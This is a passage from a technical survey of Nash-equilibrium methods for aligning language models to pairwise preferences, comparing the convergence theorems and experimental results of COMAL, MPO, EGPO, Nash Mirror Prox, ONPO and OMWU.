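The inner solver converges at the linear rate that Liu and colleagues proved for ordinary mirror descent. At the largest step size their theorem allows, each step is guaranteed to reduce the error by at least a fraction τ²/(1 + 2τ²). Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction therefore takes 468 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 46,000 at τ = 0.01. A larger τ makes each inner game easier to solve but keeps the solution closer to the policy at the start of the round.

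In the running example, each exact outer round near the equilibrium multiplies the divergence from π\* by 1/(1 + 1/(108τ²)).

| τ | Inner steps per round, for a hundredfold cut | Divergence left after one round | Rounds for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 99.1% | 500 |
| 0.1 | 468 | 51.9% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 1.1% | 1 |

Multiplying the two counts gives about 6,000, 3,300 and 46,000 inner steps, so the middle value of τ needs the fewest here. These totals are rough, particularly at τ = 1, where each round gains so little that cutting the inner error a hundredfold may not be enough to preserve the gain.

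The first version of COMAL assumed exact inner solutions. The version that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 allows errors, but in round t the KL divergence from the exact solution to the approximate one must not exceed c²/(9t⁴), where the constant c shrinks exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability falls. In the running example, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁸ in the first round, which the inner solver is guaranteed to reach in about 3,800 steps at τ = 0.1. With a thousand responses and uniform probabilities, the first round alone would need more than a billion steps. The theorem proves that the policy eventually converges, but gives no rate for the rounds. Liu and colleagues state only one rate for the original game, and it applies to solving a single regularised game without resets. With τ set in proportion to the acceptable duality gap ε, this takes on the order of 1/ε² steps,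 ignoring logarithms.

### COMAL in practice

In Liu and colleagues' three-response game, described earlier, the method did better than the theorem guarantees. They used τ = 0.1, η = 0.3 and 200 rounds of 25 inner steps. That η is above the theorem's limit of 0.196, and even at the limit, 25 steps would guarantee only a 22% cut in the inner error. The duality gap nevertheless fell to around 10⁻¹¹, while INPO's levelled off at a few hundredths. Linearising the updates around the equilibrium shows that each of these incomplete rounds cuts the divergence by roughly a quarter, compared with 81% for an exact round. In small games, at least, incomplete inner solutions slow convergence but don't prevent it.

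The first language-model test of COMAL, in the 2024 version of the paper, trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations, each on about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Liu and colleagues used INPO as the inner solver, and after 12 iterations they reset the reference and cut the step size from 500 to 100. The same pairwise preference model labelled the training data and judged the results. COMAL's best checkpoint beat the best from iterative IPO (self-play without a fixed reference) in 55.9% of comparisons, and the best from INPO at the same initial step size in 51.3%. With 805 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.8 points, so the second result is a tie. However, COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass over the prompts, by which time the other methods had begun to decline.

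The later version used larger models, 18 iterations and a reset after every sixth. The table shows COMAL's win rates.

| COMAL's opponent | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The Llama column overstates COMAL's advantage because no baseline used its step-size schedule. With a step size of 500, both iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply at the seventh iteration, so Liu and colleagues compared against their checkpoints from the sixth. COMAL switched from 500 to 10 at that point and trained for 12 more iterations. Iterative IPO and INPO were stable when run with a step size of 10 throughout, but lost to COMAL 63% and 86% of the time, respectively. On Qwen2.5-7B every method kept the same step size, and INPO differed from COMAL essentially only in never resetting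 the reference, so COMAL's eight-point lead there is better evidence that resets help. Iterative IPO, which in effect resets after every iteration, also lost, so resetting at an intermediate frequency worked best.

Cyclic preferences cannot explain these results, because the experiment had none. Liu and colleagues imitated disagreement among annotators by averaging the predictions of two Bradley–Terry models with equal weight. Let d₁ and d₂ be one response's score leads over another in the two models. The first response wins a majority when σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1, or equivalently when d₁ + d₂ > 0, so the response with the highest total score beats all the others. Their paper constructs a cycle from two such models, but with weights of 60% and 40%. Under equal weights, even unpenalised self-play would converge if its steps were exact and small. The collapse at the seventh iteration must therefore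 have come from the training procedure, and the experiment is better evidence that resets stabilise training than that they prevent cycling.

The experiments also used step sizes above the limit in the inner theorem. With ητ fixed at 1/3, the theorem requires η to be at most 2/3, but the experiments used values from 10 to 500.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang and colleagues reach the same scheme through magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference policy acts as a "magnet". Each inner step chooses

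πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ Σ π(y) P(y ≻ πₜ) − τ KL(π, μₖ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) ],

where μₖ is the magnet in the current round. For η up to τ/L², where L measures how fast win rates respond to changes in the policy, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ) per step. With L = 1 and τ = 0.1 this is about 1%, nearly the same as in COMAL. Moving the magnet to each new equilibrium then leads to the original one. The abstract advertises a linear rate, but the rate applies within a round, and the theorem about the sequence of rounds has none. Liu and colleagues write that this theorem needs exact inner solutions, while Wang and colleagues point to a result in their appendix for approximate ones.

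The algorithm they trained, *Magnetic Preference Optimization* or MPO, differs from the theory in a way that matters. To save memory, it keeps one extra model that serves as both magnet and opponent, and replaces it with the current policy at the end of each round. Within a round the opponent therefore stands still. If the round runs to convergence, it ends at

μₖ₊₁(y) ∝ μₖ(y) exp(P(y ≻ μₖ)/τ),

which is a plain mirror-descent step with η = 1/τ. Stopping early gives the same step with a smaller η. With exact updates this version would circle whenever several responses share the equilibrium. In the running example its first round ends at the IPO policy, with a duality gap of 0.107, instead of at the regularised equilibrium with 0.063.

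Three or four rounds are too few to show this. Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B for safety, using three rounds of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. A separate cost model scored the results, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | HH-Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
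| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
| No self-play, same number of prompts | −4.18 | 6.41 |

With GPT-4o as judge, the third-round model beat the starting model on 79.5% of questions and lost on 9.6%. The version without self-play won on 30.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained against one fixed opponent overfits to it, much as a policy can overfit to a reward model. Keeping the magnet fixed also gave clearly worse results. They take this as confirmation that a fixed magnet reaches only the regularised equilibrium. A simpler possible explanation is that a fixed magnet holds the policy near its starting point, and these tests reward moving away from it. Four rounds of general training raised Llama-3-8B's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, only from 33.2 to 34.0.

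### Resets with a reward instead of an opponent

Some developers already reset the reference policy when training on rewards. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's developers replaced it every 400 steps, and that using win rates instead of rewards in that procedure would give a form of COMAL.

With a fixed score r(y), the payoff does not depend on any opponent, so the difference between playing the old policy and the new one disappears. Each exact round multiplies the policy by exp(r(y)/τ), and T rounds give

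π_T(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(T r(y)/τ).

When each response has a fixed score, resetting the reference policy to the current policy after each round is mirror descent towards the highest-scoring response. After T rounds with penalty τ, the result is exactly the policy that a single round with penalty τ/T would produce, so resetting would have no benefit if exact solutions took no computation.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why moving the reference policy can help when the solver follows gradients. Its example has a single prompt whose best response has a probability of at least 1/6 under the starting model. Even then, ordinary policy-gradient training with exact gradients can take a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to bring the average reward within ε of the maximum. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, whatever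 its weight.

This happens because the gradient gives rare responses small updates. For a policy with one adjustable parameter per response, each step changes response y's parameter in proportion to its probability π(y) times the amount by which its reward r(y) exceeds the average. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.17, another has reward 0.9 and probability 0.5, and the rest have reward 0. The second response's parameter rises about twice as fast, so the best response becomes rarer even as the average reward goes up, and its gradient weakens further. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. A fixed penalty strong enough to stop it would also keep the policy from getting within ε of the maximum.

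Resetting the reference policy removes the conflict. A strong penalty keeps each round's target near its starting point, where gradients remain informative, and progress accumulates over the rounds. However, each round must reach its target accurately. Let C be the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability of giving a top-scoring response. If the KL divergence from each new policy to the exact target is at most 1/(64 C T² log(eT)), then after T rounds the average reward is within τ log(2C)/T of the maximum. For most prompts, every policy during these rounds also gives a top response at least half as often as the starting model did. With C = 6 and T = 10, the tolerance is about 0.000008. This tolerance is strict, but it shrinks only polynomially, unlike the one in COMAL's theorem.

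For policies that are linear in fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that several simplified training methods can meet the condition. PPO without clipping needs on the order of 1/ε³ gradient steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The regression loss behind the Kimi models, with its usual baseline, is slightly biased towards the old policy, so it needs a stronger penalty and about 1/ε^3.5 steps. They warn that common practice falls short, because many developers take only one to four gradient steps per round and errors compound across rounds. Their analysis treats a whole response as a single action.

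They argue that online DPO and online IPO, which keep a fixed reference, are prone to the same collapse. But their proof is for rewards, and nobody has extended it to the preference game, where the payoffs change with the policy.

### Whether the reference should stay fixed

Munos and colleagues justified the penalty on the grounds that developers may trust the starting model's behaviour and that a preference model is accurate mainly near its training data. These are also reasons to keep the reference fixed, because resetting it gradually removes the penalty's protection. Suppose μ gives a nonsensical response a probability of one in a million, but the preference model mistakenly rates it as beating every other response 90% of the time, and all other responses tie with each other. At the regularised equilibrium with τ = 0.1, the nonsensical response makes up 0.005% of answers. Each further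 round multiplies its odds by another e⁴ ≈ 55, so its share reaches 0.3% after two rounds, 14% after three and 90% after four. In the limit, the policy still has its guaranteed 50% win rate against every opponent, but only as judged by the faulty preference model.

Using a fixed reference with a small τ is no safer than resetting the reference. The number of rounds divided by τ limits the drift, so one round at τ = 0.025 does as much damage as four at τ = 0.1. A developer who resets the reference can still control the drift by stopping.

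Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could drift too far and lose quality, but argue that every round moves it closer to an equilibrium. The total movement is bounded, since the divergences KL(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) add up to at most KL(π\*, μ). However, this bound can be very large for long texts, and the equilibrium is that of the preference model, not necessarily of human preferences. The paper's experiments are stronger evidence that quality holds up. After two resets, the Llama model scored 77.5% on grade-school mathematics problems, up from 77.0% before training, and 77.2% on a programming test, down from 79.2%. One round of DPO had cut the programming score to 65.6%.

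General ability is only part of the objection. The head-to-head comparisons could not reveal the preference model's mistakes, because the same model supplied the training preferences and judged the comparisons. COMAL did less well when GPT-4, an outside judge, did the scoring. On AlpacaEval, it led iterative IPO by 53.5% to 50.6% with Llama but trailed it by 42.2% to 42.9% with Qwen, and on Arena-Hard it trailed with both. These scores show no sign of the runaway error in the example above, though two resets give such an error little time to develop. Wang and colleagues' safety results are also only partly reassuring, because their preference model was trained on safety data.

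Developers could also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses before each reset, so that the preference model stays accurate on such responses. Both groups instead kept their preference models fixed throughout training.

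## Extragradient and optimistic updates: faster convergence (2025)

Each proximal-point round in COMAL needs an inner algorithm, because the new policy has to respond to itself. Several 2025 papers replace that algorithm with an estimate of the next opponent that takes little compute. *Extragradient* methods take a trial step and play against the result, while *optimistic* methods extrapolate from the previous step's win rates. Both ideas predate these papers, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) traces the optimistic update to a 1980 paper by Popov.

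### Why looking ahead stops the circling

Without a KL penalty, the extragradient step is

π′(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)), then πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π′)).

An ordinary self-play step from πₜ produces the trial policy π′. The second step also starts from πₜ but uses the win rates against π′.

In the running example, the reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and η = 10 give the trial policy (0.48, 0.16, 0.36). Against this trial policy, the win rates of A, B and C differ from one half by −0.034, −0.019 and +0.054. Multiplying these differences by 10, exponentiating them and reweighting the *reference* probabilities by the results gives the new policy (0.36, 0.21, 0.43). The KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.057 to 0.045, whereas the plain step raised it to 0.100.

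The earlier drift formula explains the difference. If some equilibrium uses every response, a step against opponent π′ changes the divergence by

log Σ πₜ(y) exp(η (P(y ≻ π′) − 1/2)).

When the opponent is πₜ itself, the average of the exponent is zero and only the outward drift remains, about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. But the trial policy beats πₜ. Taking logarithms of its update shows by exactly how much:

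η [P(π′ ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] = KL(π′, πₜ) + KL(πₜ, π′).

For small steps, the right-hand side is about η² times the same variance. Playing against π′ therefore adds an inward pull twice as large as the outward drift, so the net drift is inward and as large as the original outward drift.

Optimistic methods get nearly the same effect without a separate trial step. They use twice the current win rates minus the previous ones, which is what the next win rates would be if they changed by the same amount again. The table shows the factor by which one step multiplies the KL divergence when the policy is close to the running example's equilibrium.

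| η | Plain step | Extragradient | Optimistic | Exact proximal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.009 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 1.231 | 0.822 | 0.636 | 0.812 |
| 10 | 1.926 | 0.931 | 3.434 | 0.519 |

Both guesses are almost as good as the exact proximal step when steps are short, but long steps make them fail because the real opponent ends up far from the predicted one. Every theorem below therefore limits η, whereas the exact proximal step works for any η.

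### EGPO and Nash Mirror Prox are the same update

Zhou and colleagues applied the trial step to the regularised game. Their *extragradient preference optimization*, or EGPO, has two half-steps:

πₜ₊½(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)),

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ₊½)).

The first half-step is ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game, the update behind INPO. The second repeats it from the same starting point against the improved opponent. With exact win rates, the final policy satisfies

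KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π\*, π₀),

where π\* is the regularised equilibrium. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step and there is no floor.

However, the theorem requires a step size η ≤ 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, N already exceeds 10¹⁴ for three-token responses, so the guarantee only covers step sizes too small to use in training language models.

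This limit comes from the proof and not from the algorithm. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, developed a method called Nash Mirror Prox at about the same time. Each of its half-steps solves

maximise over π: Σ π(y) P(y ≻ opponent) − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₖ),

with πₖ as the opponent in the first half-step and the result of the first as the opponent in the second. The usual algebra gives the solution

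π(y) ∝ πₖ(y)^(1/(1+ητ)) μ(y)^(ητ/(1+ητ)) exp(η P(y ≻ opponent)/(1+ητ)).

This is EGPO's formula with η/(1+ητ) in place of η. With exact updates the two methods therefore produce the same sequence of policies. The Nash Mirror Prox theorem allows η up to 2 for any τ up to 1/2, whatever the number of responses, and at η = 2 it guarantees

KL(π\*, π_K) ≤ (1/(2τ)) (1 + 2τ)^(−K).

In EGPO's notation, the permitted step size is 1/(τ + 1/2). Zhou and colleagues' proof has a factor of N because it bounds the effect of a change in the opponent by a sum over all responses, although the largest entry of the preference table would be enough.

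Looking ahead allows much longer steps than ordinary mirror descent can take. Each step cuts the error by a fraction of about 2τ instead of τ². With τ = 0.1, that is 17% instead of 1%. At τ = 0.00007, halving the error bound takes about 5,000 steps instead of more than 100 million. Each extragradient step needs two sets of win rates, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. Nobody has proved that 2τ is the best possible, and Tiapkin and colleagues know of no lower bound for this setting.

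### A small τ amplifies noise

Real training estimates win rates from a limited number of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues model this by adding an independent, zero-mean error to each response's win rate, with variance of at most about σ². The linear rate survives, but the error no longer goes to zero:

KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π\*, π₀) + 4σ² log(3N)/τ.

For the opposite direction, KL(π_T, π\*), the noise term is 8σ² log(3N)/(ητ²), the value listed in the paper's summary table. For both divergences, a smaller τ raises the noise floor.

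The penalty has this effect because it shrinks past errors. Each step keeps a fraction 1 − ητ of the accumulated error in the log-probabilities and adds a new error of size ησ. If we ignore the opponent's reaction, the accumulated variance settles at about ησ²/(2τ). Suppose that η = 1 and that each response gets one comparison per update, so that σ² is at most 1/4. The typical error then multiplies or divides a probability by up to about 3 at τ = 0.1, and up to about 35 at τ = 0.01.

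In this rough calculation, shorter steps (smaller η) reduce the noise, as one would expect when more comparisons contribute to the average. But the theorem's first noise term doesn't depend on η, and its second grows as η shrinks, which suggests that the bounds are loose.

Noise also reduces the speed advantage. To keep the accumulated error constant as τ falls, a developer can increase the number of comparisons per step in proportion to 1/τ or reduce the step size in proportion to τ. Either way, the total number of comparisons grows as 1/τ². With exact win rates, the algorithm would need only about 1/τ steps.

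### From the regularised game to the original one

Neither method needs changing to reach the original equilibrium approximately. It is enough to choose τ small. Let the reference policy be uniform over N responses, so that no opponent's KL divergence from it can exceed log N. The earlier bound on the regularised equilibrium then becomes

P(π′ ≻ π\*) ≤ 1/2 + τ log N,

and the duality gap of π\* in the original game is at most 2τ log N. Zhou and colleagues' choice of τ = ε/(4 log N) makes this ε/2. The other half of the allowance covers the distance between π_T and π\*, which adds at most √(2 KL(π\*, π_T)) to the gap. That term shrinks exponentially, so reaching a gap of ε takes about

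(1/(ητ)) × a logarithm = (4 log N/(ηε)) × a logarithm

steps. Apart from logarithms, this is proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary mirror descent.

For a thousand responses and a best opponent held to a 51% win rate (ε = 0.02), τ comes out at 0.0007. The bounds then ask for roughly these numbers of steps:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Extragradient, η = 2 in the Nash Mirror Prox formula | 11,000 |
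| Extragradient, EGPO's published limit on η | 33 million |
| Mirror descent with the same τ | 23 million |
| Average of plain self-play, no penalty | 35,000 |

The last row shows that averaging is not slow, but it requires storing 35,000 policies. The extragradient result gives a comparable guarantee for a single policy, though only if the developer fixes ε in advance. For long answers, the required τ is tiny, so the noise problem returns.

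### One gradient step instead of an inner loop

SPPO, INPO and MPO define each new policy as the minimiser of a loss. In practice a few gradient steps have to stand in for the minimisation, and the leftover error carries over into the next iteration. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by showing that each half-step of EGPO is exactly one gradient step on an online IPO loss:

[ log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(μ(y)/μ(y′)) − (P(y ≻ ρ) − P(y′ ≻ ρ))/τ ]².

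The opponent ρ is πₜ in the first half-step and πₜ₊½ in the second, and both gradient steps start from the parameters of πₜ. A single comparison with a response from ρ can replace each of the two win rates without biasing the gradient.

The equivalence depends on drawing y and y′ uniformly from all responses, so that each response's log-probability moves in proportion to its own error. When responses are sampled from the policy, as is usual, the log-probabilities of rare responses barely change. Uniform sampling doesn't work for text because nearly every string of tokens is nonsense, so Zhou and colleagues sampled from the current policy at temperature 2, restricted to the ten likeliest tokens at each position. Because of this substitution, and because a neural network shares its parameters between responses, the update only approximates EGPO for language models, though it still needs no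 inner loop.

In the simulations where Nash-MD levelled off, EGPO's regularised duality gap kept falling by a constant factor per step, as the theorem predicts. EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01. For larger τ, ordinary mirror descent did about as well.

In the language-model test, one copy of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on public preference data, supplied the preferences and judged the results. A second copy served as the policy and was trained for ten epochs on prompts from a safety dataset. The table shows the two best checkpoints of each method.

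| Method | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, online IPO form | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Mirror descent, online IPO form | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG, TRL version | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

Zhou and colleagues read the large gap between the two forms of Nash-MD as evidence for single-step updates, but the two forms also come from different code bases, which could explain part of it. MPO does worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beats Nash-MD head to head, which they call non-transitive behaviour. This is not a cycle, since MPO beats both Nash-MD and the reference. Policies can show the same pattern even when the responses to each prompt have perfectly consistent scores.

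Nash Mirror Prox departs further from its theory when it trains a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues dropped the two half-steps and took ordinary self-play gradient steps, with penalties that pull the policy towards μ and towards a slowly moving average of its own parameters. If the average moves a fraction κ of the way towards the current parameters at each step, about 1/κ gradient steps replace one proximal step. In a synthetic game, the method did no better than online IPO for the first 500 steps, but with a shrinking κ it did better after about 1,000. EGPO did worse in this game, although it had performed best in Zhou and colleagues' own simulations.

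On Gemma-2B with κ = 0.1, the method won 53.8% of comparisons against the same self-play without the moving average, 52.9% against online IPO and 64.0% against Nash-MD, with stated margins of about 1.2 points. The first comparison isolates the effect of the extra penalty, so the benefit looks real but small. The paper names a Gemma-2B model as the pairwise judge, but a poster by Tiapkin and colleagues lists the same win rates and names a stronger Gemma-9B model, which would make the test more independent.

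### ONPO: optimism without a penalty

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025), returned to the original game with the optimistic update. Their *optimistic Nash policy optimization*, or ONPO, keeps an auxiliary policy π′ₜ and computes

πₜ(y) ∝ π′ₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ₋₁)), then π′ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π′ₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)).

The first line uses the last opponent to predict the next one, and the second corrects the auxiliary policy once the actual win rates are known. Eliminating π′ₜ gives the optimistic rule that Daskalakis and Panageas studied. Unlike EGPO, ONPO needs only one set of comparisons per step.

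The average policy's duality gap falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain self-play. In self-play, the forecast error is small whenever the policy moves slowly, and a negative term in the regret bound for the policy's movement cancels this error. The printed bound is 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one, but this cannot be right for large D. Suppose one response has a starting probability of e^(−16) and beats all others 60% of the time, while the others tie. At the prescribed η = 1/2, its odds grow by about 5% per step, so its probability is still negligible after 160 steps. The average policy then has a gap of 0.2, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.1. The standard argument gives a bound of 4D/T, or 0.4 in this example. D is large for text because it equals the negative log-probability of the least likely response under the starting policy.

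Zhang and colleagues also claim that the last policy converges linearly when the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8. This follows from *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which proved it for zero-sum games in general. The rate depends on the game, and the equilibrium is not unique if any answer to which it gives positive probability has an exact paraphrase.

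ONPO trains both policies with INPO-style regressions on the same batch of comparisons. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
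| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

Zhang and colleagues consider the AlpacaEval gains consistent with the better bound. This is doubtful because they describe three iterations as typical. Both policies start equal, so ONPO's first update is a plain self-play step of length 2η. After the second update, the first round of win rates has weight η and the second has weight 2η. Over so few rounds, optimism amounts to a longer step that favours recent comparisons. Step length alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since ONPO beat the baselines on Mistral at every η from 67 to 200. But three rounds are too few for circling, or correcting it, to matter much.

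### OMWU and the response that nobody should use

The exact form of ONPO's update is optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU). Chen and colleagues proved in December 2025 that OMWU's last policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial burn-in period, even when there are many equilibria. They assume that at least one equilibrium gives every response some probability. Under this assumption, the limit is the equilibrium π\* with the smallest KL divergence KL(π\*, π₁) from the starting policy π₁, so a uniform start leads to the most evenly spread equilibrium.

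Two constants set the speed. Let q be the smallest probability that π\* gives any response. The second constant, C, measures how strongly the game reacts to mistakes: it is the smallest value, over all policies that are not equilibria, of

(largest deviation of any response's win rate from 1/2) / (total difference in probabilities from the nearest equilibrium).

The nearest equilibrium is again the one closest in KL divergence. If C is small, a policy can be far from equilibrium while all win rates against it stay near one half, so the update gets only a weak signal. The burn-in takes up to about N²/(q⁶C⁴) steps, ignoring the dependence on η and the starting divergence. After that, the error shrinks by a fraction on the order of η²q³C² per step.

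In the running example, q = 1/3 and C = 1/8, so the fraction is about η²/1,700, while the true figure near equilibrium is η²/108. The rate from Chen and colleagues is still far better than the older one from Wei and colleagues, which has N^(−3/q) in place of q³. With ten responses and a uniform equilibrium, q³ is 10⁻³ and N^(−3/q) is 10⁻³⁰.

The assumption, which Chen and colleagues call natural, is essentially the one behind COMAL's theorem, and it fails for text because the possible responses include gibberish. Even without gibberish it would rarely hold. If the preference for each pair is random, independent and symmetric around 1/2, reversing all of one response's comparisons gives an equally likely preference table. It also flips the sign of that response's entry in the only vector that could be a full equilibrium, so all sign patterns are equally likely. A full equilibrium requires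 every entry to have the same sign, which has probability 2^(1−N) when the number of responses, N, is odd. When N is even, the probability is zero because such a vector almost never exists. The probability is 1/4 for three responses and about 10⁻³⁰ for 101. Where the assumption does hold, q is at most 1/N, so with a million responses q³ is at most 10⁻¹⁸.

The experiments used random games built to have such equilibria, with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural networks. OMWU converged linearly in the tabular games and did best with networks too, while the penalised methods levelled off at a gap set by τ = 0.001. SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge. ONPO and OMWU have the same update when it is computed exactly, so ONPO's failure must come from its inner loop, which had only ten gradient steps. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test a language model.

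### Arbitrarily slow convergence

A year and a half earlier, Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) had proved a seemingly opposite result in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. No bound on OMWU's last-iterate gap can go to zero if it depends only on the number of actions and the number of steps. The same holds for a wider class of optimistic methods that choose actions from the running total of all past payoffs.

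Their example is a game with two actions per player and a small parameter δ. At equilibrium, the row player uses the second action with probability about δ, and the column player splits roughly evenly. From an even start, the row player soon plays the first action nearly all the time, and the column player moves away from its equilibrium. The column player's incentive to return is at most δ per step, so returning takes on the order of 1/δ steps. Meanwhile, the row player's first action keeps earning more than the second, and its cumulative lead grows to order 1/δ. Once the column player passes its equilibrium, the second action earns more, but the row player takes about another 1/δ steps to switch because the first action's lead must first disappear. The column player therefore overshoots, and the duality gap is still above a fixed constant. Later cycles are smaller, and the players eventually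 converge. Before the row player switched, its probability of playing the first action came within e^(−50) of 1, and Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to simulate it.

This game can easily be turned into a preference game with four responses. Each response specifies one action for each role, and a coin toss decides which response plays which role. If OMWU starts from the uniform distribution, its probabilities for the two roles stay independent and change as they would in the original game with half the step size. The example of slow convergence therefore applies to preference games too.

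It also satisfies Chen and colleagues' assumption. The two results are consistent because Chen and colleagues guarantee a linear rate for each game separately, while Cai and colleagues rule out a single rate for all games. The limiting equilibrium uses all four responses, the rarest with a probability q of about δ/2. Chen and colleagues' burn-in bound therefore grows at least as fast as 1/δ⁶, well above the 1/δ steps that Cai and colleagues prove necessary.

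Orabona filled the remaining gap in June 2026 by proving that OMWU's last policy always converges if η is small enough, without assuming that the equilibrium is unique or restricting which responses it uses. For preference games, any η below 2/3 is small enough. The proof gives no convergence rate, and Cai and colleagues' example shows that no universal rate is possible. Orabona found the key lemma with the help of ChatGPT.

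The KL penalty makes old win rates lose influence on the policy, which is how EGPO and Nash Mirror Prox can have convergence rates that hold for every game. Old win rates also lose influence in optimistic gradient descent, which uses squared distance instead of KL, and its last policy has a gap of order 1/√T in any game of a given size. But the algorithm has to project the probabilities back onto valid distributions after each step, which is impractical for a neural network.

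### The methods compared

All guarantees in the table are for exact updates. The fourth column shows the factor by which the number of steps increases when τ is ten times smaller. "Inner loop" refers to the versions that train neural networks.

| Method | Target | Guarantee | Tenfold smaller τ | Policy covered | Inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO, DNO | original | gap of order 1/√T | no τ | average | SPPO and DNO |
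| Nash-MD | regularised | KL of order 1/(τ²T) | ×100 | last | no |
| Online IPO | regularised | equilibrium is a stationary point | – | last | no |
| INPO | regularised | KL of order 1/(τ²T) | ×100 | last | yes |
| Mirror descent, constant η | regularised | KL falls by about τ² per step | ×100 | last | optional |
| COMAL, MPO | original | as above within a round, no rate over rounds | ×100 per round | last | yes |
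| EGPO, Nash Mirror Prox | regularised | KL falls by about 2τ per step | ×10 | last | no |
| The same with τ proportional to ε | original | gap of ε in about 1/ε steps | – | last | no |
| ONPO | original | gap of order 1/T; linear if the equilibrium is unique | no τ | average; last if unique | yes |
| OMWU | original | linear after burn-in if an equilibrium uses every response; otherwise no rate | no τ | last | no |

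The papers' tables conflict in several places. Zhou and colleagues list mirror descent as converging only on average, although its last policy converges in their simulations and Liu and colleagues prove a linear rate. Zhou and colleagues also give MPO and EGPO nearly identical rates in terms of η and τ, whereas Tiapkin and colleagues give MPO a rate that depends on τ², because MPO's theorem limits η to a multiple of τ.

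For the original game, Zhou et al. and Chen et al. say EGPO needs about 1/ε steps, while Tiapkin et al. say N/ε. EGPO's published theorem implies N/ε because its limit on η shrinks with N, but the algorithm itself needs only about 1/ε. Two of the tables list MPO's guarantee for the original game as asymptotic, while Chen et al. list it as 1/ε². Zhou et al. and Chen et al. both say ONPO has no last-iterate guarantee, perhaps because they worked from an earlier version of the paper. Chen et al. list log(1/ε) steps for OMWU, which leaves out the burn-in and both constants.

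## Convergence guarantees for neural-network policies (2025–2026)

The guarantees compared above hold for exact updates to policies stored as tables. A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same billions of parameters, and training changes those parameters through noisy gradient steps, so the proofs for tables fail in two places.

Convexity is one property that can be lost when a neural network replaces a tabular policy. With a tabular policy, the expected win rate is linear in the probabilities and the KL penalty is convex, so following the gradient leads to the best response. A network's parameters affect the probabilities nonlinearly. Suppose there are two responses and a single parameter θ, and the better response has probability σ(θ). When that probability is 0.1%, the gradient of the win rate is about 250 times weaker than at 50%, however good the response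 is.

The other is that the opponent changes during training. In ordinary training the objective is fixed, so any step that lowers the loss is progress. In self-play, a policy can beat its previous version and still become easier to exploit, as can happen with DNO's exact updates. The proofs for tabular policies control this with KL identities that hold for exact updates but not for gradient steps on a network.

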